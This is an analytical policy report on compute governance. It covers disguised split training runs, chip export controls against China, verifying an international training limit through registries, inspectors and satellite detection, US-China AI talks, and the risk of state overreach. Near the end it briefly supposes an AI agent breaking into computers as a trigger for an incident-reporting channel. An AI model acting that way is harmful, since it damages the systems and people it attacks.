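A customer could also split one run among several providers. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and a RAND analysis that Ansari cites shows how someone could have disguised it as 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Providers can count each customer's chip-hours without reading any code, and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold. But they would have to share those totals to notice a split run, and no provider is currently required to.

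Licensing at home can hurt the second goal, staying ahead of a rival. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a licence that delayed every leading model by 60 days would use up more than a quarter of that lead. The loss would be smaller if inspectors worked while the developer was still preparing its data and chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a reason to make inspections quick, but a weak reason to skip them, because a lead doesn't protect anyone from an accident at home.

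### Goal 2: denying large-scale compute to a rival state

If this goal is stated as preventing any organisation in China from completing a run of 10^26 operations within a year, it is already out of reach. Such a run would take about 8,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is about 80 times that number.

A relative goal, such as keeping China's total compute below a tenth of America's, is more realistic. The five US hyperscalers owned about fourteen times as much compute as all Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Including Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips would lower the ratio to about nine, and counting rented chips would lower it further. A set of measures for this goal has to slow the growth of China's supply from every source, so officials need to track sales, rentals, diversion and Chinese production.

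| Measure | Effect | Readiness | Cost | Legal authority | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | High for lawful sales | In use | Lost sales | Strong | Gives Huawei customers | Until Chinese chips catch up |
| Limits on renting abroad | High for large clusters, low for small ones | In force | Heavy checks on data centres | Disputed, especially for installed chips | Annoys friendly governments | Depends on courts and Congress |
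| Controls on chipmaking equipment | High | In use | Lost sales for a few firms | Strong at home, but needs Dutch help | Encourages Chinese machines | Probably the longest |
| Location checks | Warns of diversion | Near-term | Low | Clearer if Congress requires them | Buyers fear surveillance | Until owners learn to cheat |
| Seizure, blacklisting and prosecution | Moderate | In use, but slow | Moderate | Strong at home, weak abroad | Can hit innocent firms | High |

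Licences and equipment controls, which both act before the fact, are the main measures for this goal. Seizures and blacklists support them by making smuggling less profitable, and location checks help officials decide where to use these penalties. Equipment controls deserve more attention than they usually get, because they are the only measure in the table that affects the chips China makes for itself.

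The legal authority for a control weakens as the control moves away from the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security clearly has the authority to block a chip's export. Its authority over a rental contract for a chip that arrived years ago is doubtful, as WilmerHale argued about the November rule, and it has none over a Huawei chip made in China without American technology.

Stricter controls aren't always better. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very harsh controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while buyers can evade lax ones. The model can't be used to tell whether the current rules are too harsh or too lax. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 because they were trying to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, the controls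 are still holding China back a good deal, but an offer to relax them is losing its appeal.

The controls also invite retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month.

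### Goal 3: verifying an international limit on training

The goal here is for countries that don't trust each other to confirm that nobody is training a model above an agreed size. Inspectors have to see new and existing chips and how people use them. They may have to stop a government from exceeding the limit, and a government can use soldiers to keep them out of a data centre and order its companies to lie. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 is close to adoption, though several are detailed.

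#### Where the eight proposals agree

The eight papers agree almost completely on two measures. Seven would use on-site inspectors, and seven would set up a registry of where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten don't list a location registry for the eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but it does propose a global registry of the compute supply and checks on chips' locations after sale.

The agreement among the eight proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are closer to several versions of one idea than to eight independent opinions. Scher is the lead author of two, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from one of them.

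The number after each measure in this table shows how many of the proposals include it.

| Measure | Effect | Readiness | Cost | Legal authority | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production tracking (6) | High for new chips | Near-term | Low, since factories are few | Consent of each chipmaking country | Reveals orders | High while factories are few |
| Chip location registry (7) | High for declared chips | Near-term | Moderate | New duty on owners | Gives spies a list of targets | High |
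| On-site inspectors (7) | High at declared sites | Ready | High | Treaty and domestic law | Exposes trade secrets | High |
| Challenge inspections (6) | High if intelligence is good | Ready | Moderate | Hard, since owners may object | Can be a cover for spying | Depends on intelligence |
| Satellite surveillance (6) | High for large sites | Ready | Low | No consent needed | Few | Falls as sites shrink |
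| Cryptographic proof of training (4) | High if it works | Needs research | Unknown | New duty on developers | Fewer secrets exposed | Unknown |
| Whistleblower protection (5) | Hard to predict | Ready | Low | Domestic law | False accusations | High |

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a site that a country hasn't declared. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has the right to conduct such inspections. Most of this package acts before a forbidden training run can finish, but it includes few measures for responding to a breach.

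The proposals disagree most about where to set the limit. Of the four that name one, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest, at 10^24 operations per run. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25, and Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both set the limit at 10^27. These last two proposals also limit the speed of computing clusters. Miotti and colleagues set that limit at 10^19 operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and Aguirre sets it at 10^20.

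#### The "pause button"

Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to halt dangerous training worldwide. Their "Compute Pause Button" has three parts: limits built into the chips, tracking of chips and their users, and laws such as export controls and production quotas. They compare these parts to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed.

On that reasoning, the pause button can't work yet, because the limits inside chips still need research. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all the mechanisms are ready. They also cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028, several years before such chips would be widespread on Ansari's timetable. A pause this decade would have to use inspectors instead of limits inside chips.

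They chose compute as the trigger because tests can reveal only the dangers that testers think of, but they would still use tests to update the limit. If a new model matched an older one's scores with half the compute, an expert panel could halve the limit. This is a sensible way to keep pace with better methods, though each cut would also forbid some runs that had been legal.

The proposed ceiling of 10^25 is strict even as a starting point. Meta used almost four times as much compute to train Llama 3.1, released in 2024. A ban at that level would therefore stop developers from repeating training runs they completed years ago, which makes it much harder to negotiate than a ban on models larger than any that exist.

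#### Tracking new chips and watching declared ones

New chips are the easier part because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten add two bottlenecks to the familiar ones. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could check a factory's reported chip output against the memory it received. An H100 needs five stacks, so a factory that reports 100,000 H100s but took delivery of 600,000 stacks would have to account for the extra 100,000.

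In the worst case, the parties could halt production at any factory they couldn't track. That would be a serious demand on China, whose own factories supply Huawei.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the problem is solvable for chips in declared facilities, even without sophisticated hardware. Inspectors would have continuous access, cameras would watch the machines, and anyone could cut the power to a building if doubts remained. Their confidence depends on every chip being moved into a monitored facility, a step that only the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes. Without it, inspectors would have to cover thousands of scattered sites.

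Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and private companies have constitutional protection against searches. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1998 by passing a law to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets officials seek a warrant if an owner refuses an inspection. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, point out that it remains unclear whether the government can force a technology company to help investigators. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it get into a suspect's iPhone, but found another way in before a court had settled the question.

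#### Undeclared data centres

The hard part is accounting for existing chips. Epoch AI identified data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

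Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it usually has cooling towers or water-cooled plant, which are unusual on a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Smaller clusters are harder to identify, because the rooftop equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

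Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it makes sense that larger data centres are easier to find.

Combining these sizes with the speed of an H100 at 40% of its peak shows which limits satellites could help to enforce.

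| Hidden cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Looks like an ordinary building | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
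| 100 H100s | Fits in a container | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

A limit of 10^27 is fairly easy to check, because breaking it within a year would require a huge site. A limit of 10^24 is almost impossible to check, because someone could break it in a month in an ordinary-looking building. The strictest limits would prevent the most if everyone obeyed them, but they are also the easiest to evade. Of the four proposals that name a limit, only the two at 10^27 fit comfortably with what satellites can detect.

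The limit also determines how much time there is to respond. If inspectors found a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips after two months, they would have eight months left to stop a run of 10^27 operations. A run of 10^24 operations on 10,000 chips would finish before inspectors could enter the country.

A state could evade even the high limit in two ways. It might disguise the cooling or put the cluster inside an existing factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100s with full confidence. The state could also link many small sites over the internet. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a model whose scattered computers had to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. Informants would help with both, though they take far greater risks in a country where reporting a state secret can mean prison.

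#### How far the comparison with uranium goes

People who favour an international limit often compare AI chips with enriched uranium. Both have peaceful and military uses, are expensive, and come from a few suppliers whose output inspectors can count. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects plants and uses satellite images, and several of the eight proposals copy this approach closely. According to Ansari, Mauricio Baker, lead author on one of them, argues that with some preparation, checking compliance with an AI agreement would be no harder than the problems arms-control inspectors have already managed.

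AI chips differ from uranium in several ways that weaken the comparison. Uranium is radioactive, so a detector at a border can find it, while a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. Uranium's enrichment level also gives some indication of its purpose, since ordinary reactor fuel is under 5% uranium-235 and weapons usually need around 90%. An H100 gives no such indication, because the same chip can be used to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model.

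The amount of compute needed for a dangerous model can also change much faster than the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure is fairly stable because it depends on physics. If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by 96% in three years. Stolen model weights can also be copied, unlike a stolen bomb.

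In other ways chips are easier to control than uranium. A hidden stock of uranium can stay usable for centuries, but chips need a lot of electricity to run and are out of date within several years. If a country stopped all new chips from leaking out, its rival's secret stock would lose value on its own. Good production tracking can therefore slowly make up for poor detection, which matters more than supporters of a treaty usually acknowledge.

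The nuclear agreements also took a long time. The IAEA's statute came into force eleven years after the United States first proposed international control in 1946, as Bernabei and colleagues recount. They nevertheless conclude that the main constraint on regulating compute is political, while Ansari stresses that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Both can be right, because inspectors and satellites could check a limit of 10^27 with today's technology if governments allowed it. But governments might allow it only if the checks didn't expose each company's secrets, and that needs technology that doesn't exist yet.

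#### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are talking about AI, but they are a long way from agreeing to limit AI training. In September 2026 they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described it as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, together with a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

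On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders cannot check what the two leaders promised.

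The incident channel is the most practical part, and it depends on measures from the first goal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But American state laws may not define such a break-in as a reportable incident if nobody is hurt and the damage is limited, so the US government could have nothing to pass on.

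Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A later agreement is still possible, since rivals have signed arms treaties before, but officials have so far described nothing that includes inspections or limits on training runs.

### Does denying chips make an agreement less likely?

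The November export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts said the new curbs would test the fragile truce between the US and China. There are practical reasons to think the second goal makes the third harder.

A country that can't buy the best chips gains little by joining a registry of them. It also has a strong reason to build its own factories, which would remove the bottleneck that production tracking relies on. It may suspect that inspectors are looking for the next target for export controls. China may also have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, which their owners won't want to declare. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for those chips, but promising one would reward the smugglers that the United States is trying to deter.

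The argument for denying China chips is that the United States could then offer them in exchange for inspections, which it couldn't do if China could already buy them. In the 1950s, countries accepted nuclear inspections partly because they got civilian technology in return. This works only while China wants the chips badly enough, and the weak demand for H200s suggests that second-best chips won't be enough. Better chips would make a stronger offer, but China would keep them if it later expelled the inspectors.

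The controls probably help a negotiation for a few years and harm it after that. If a government wants both goals, it should avoid measures that make inspection pointless and favour ones that could later serve a treaty. Location checks that report to an independent body are a good example, since the same servers could later report to inspectors from both sides. Ansari recommends building governance first at home, then between pairs of countries, and only later in a treaty, as happened with nuclear weapons.

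### Who would control a complete package

Combined, these measures could let one authority see who owns every large cluster and what is running on it, refuse new runs and cut off anyone it suspects, even though most of the measures look modest individually. A government could use these powers against an opposition newspaper's cloud provider or a university that published unwelcome research. Ansari also lists as dangers capture by established AI companies and the suppression of open-source work.

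Large companies can benefit from these measures even if nobody conspired to favour them. If obtaining a licence costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Companies that track chips or check customers for the government also learn a great deal about their competitors.

Countries without chips have a similar complaint. Bernabei and colleagues report that a French government commission said the 2023 US executive order would reinforce "American dominance". Ansari cites researchers who use the term "Compute Desert" for countries with so little hardware that compute governance gives them no influence over AI, though they would still have to live with the results.

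#### Exempting small-scale compute

The usual safeguard is to exempt small users, but the proposals differ widely on what counts as small. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters starting at about 16 H100s, which cost around $400,000 and fit in two servers. Miotti and colleagues would require licenses starting at 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre would require them starting at about 1,000 H100s, which cost some $25 million. Many university departments could afford a cluster that Scher and colleagues would monitor, but almost none could afford one large enough to need a license under Aguirre's proposal.

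The size of cluster that a government can exempt from monitoring depends on its limit on training. If the limit is 10^27 operations, it can exempt clusters of 1,000 H100s, because such a cluster would need 80 years to exceed it. If the limit is 10^24, anyone with an exempt cluster of that size could exceed it in a month. People who worry about both catastrophe and state power should therefore prefer a high limit with a generous exemption, at least until someone shows that models well below that limit are dangerous enough to justify monitoring thousands more buildings.

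#### Periodic review

Better training methods, by contrast, would require officials to lower the limit and watch smaller clusters to keep covering the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An authority that lowered its threshold from the first size to the second could end up supervising at least seven times as many sites without any vote to expand its oversight.

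A fixed review date would force that vote. The powers could lapse every three years unless the legislature renewed them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to change thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, and speed matters if a new method suddenly makes dangerous models cheap to train. One compromise is to let the regulator raise a threshold by itself, since that reduces its power, but require the legislature's approval to keep a threshold lowered for more than six months.

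#### Due process and limits on information

The body that inspects a company shouldn't also decide its punishment. Due process for licences would also require a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal to someone outside the agency. If the agency misses the deadline, an ordinary training run could be approved by default, but a run above the highest compute threshold would still need the agency's approval.

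Officials also can't misuse data they never collect. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that software on the chip should record only a few things, such as snapshots of the weights or whether a run has passed the threshold, and never the training data. Snapshots are still extremely sensitive, so inspectors should examine them on the developer's premises and take away only the result.

An international inspectorate makes due process harder, because a company accused by foreign inspectors has no obvious court to go to. The agreement could require inspectors to take every accusation through the company's own government first. But that government may have told the company to cheat, and the training run would continue while the government considered the evidence.
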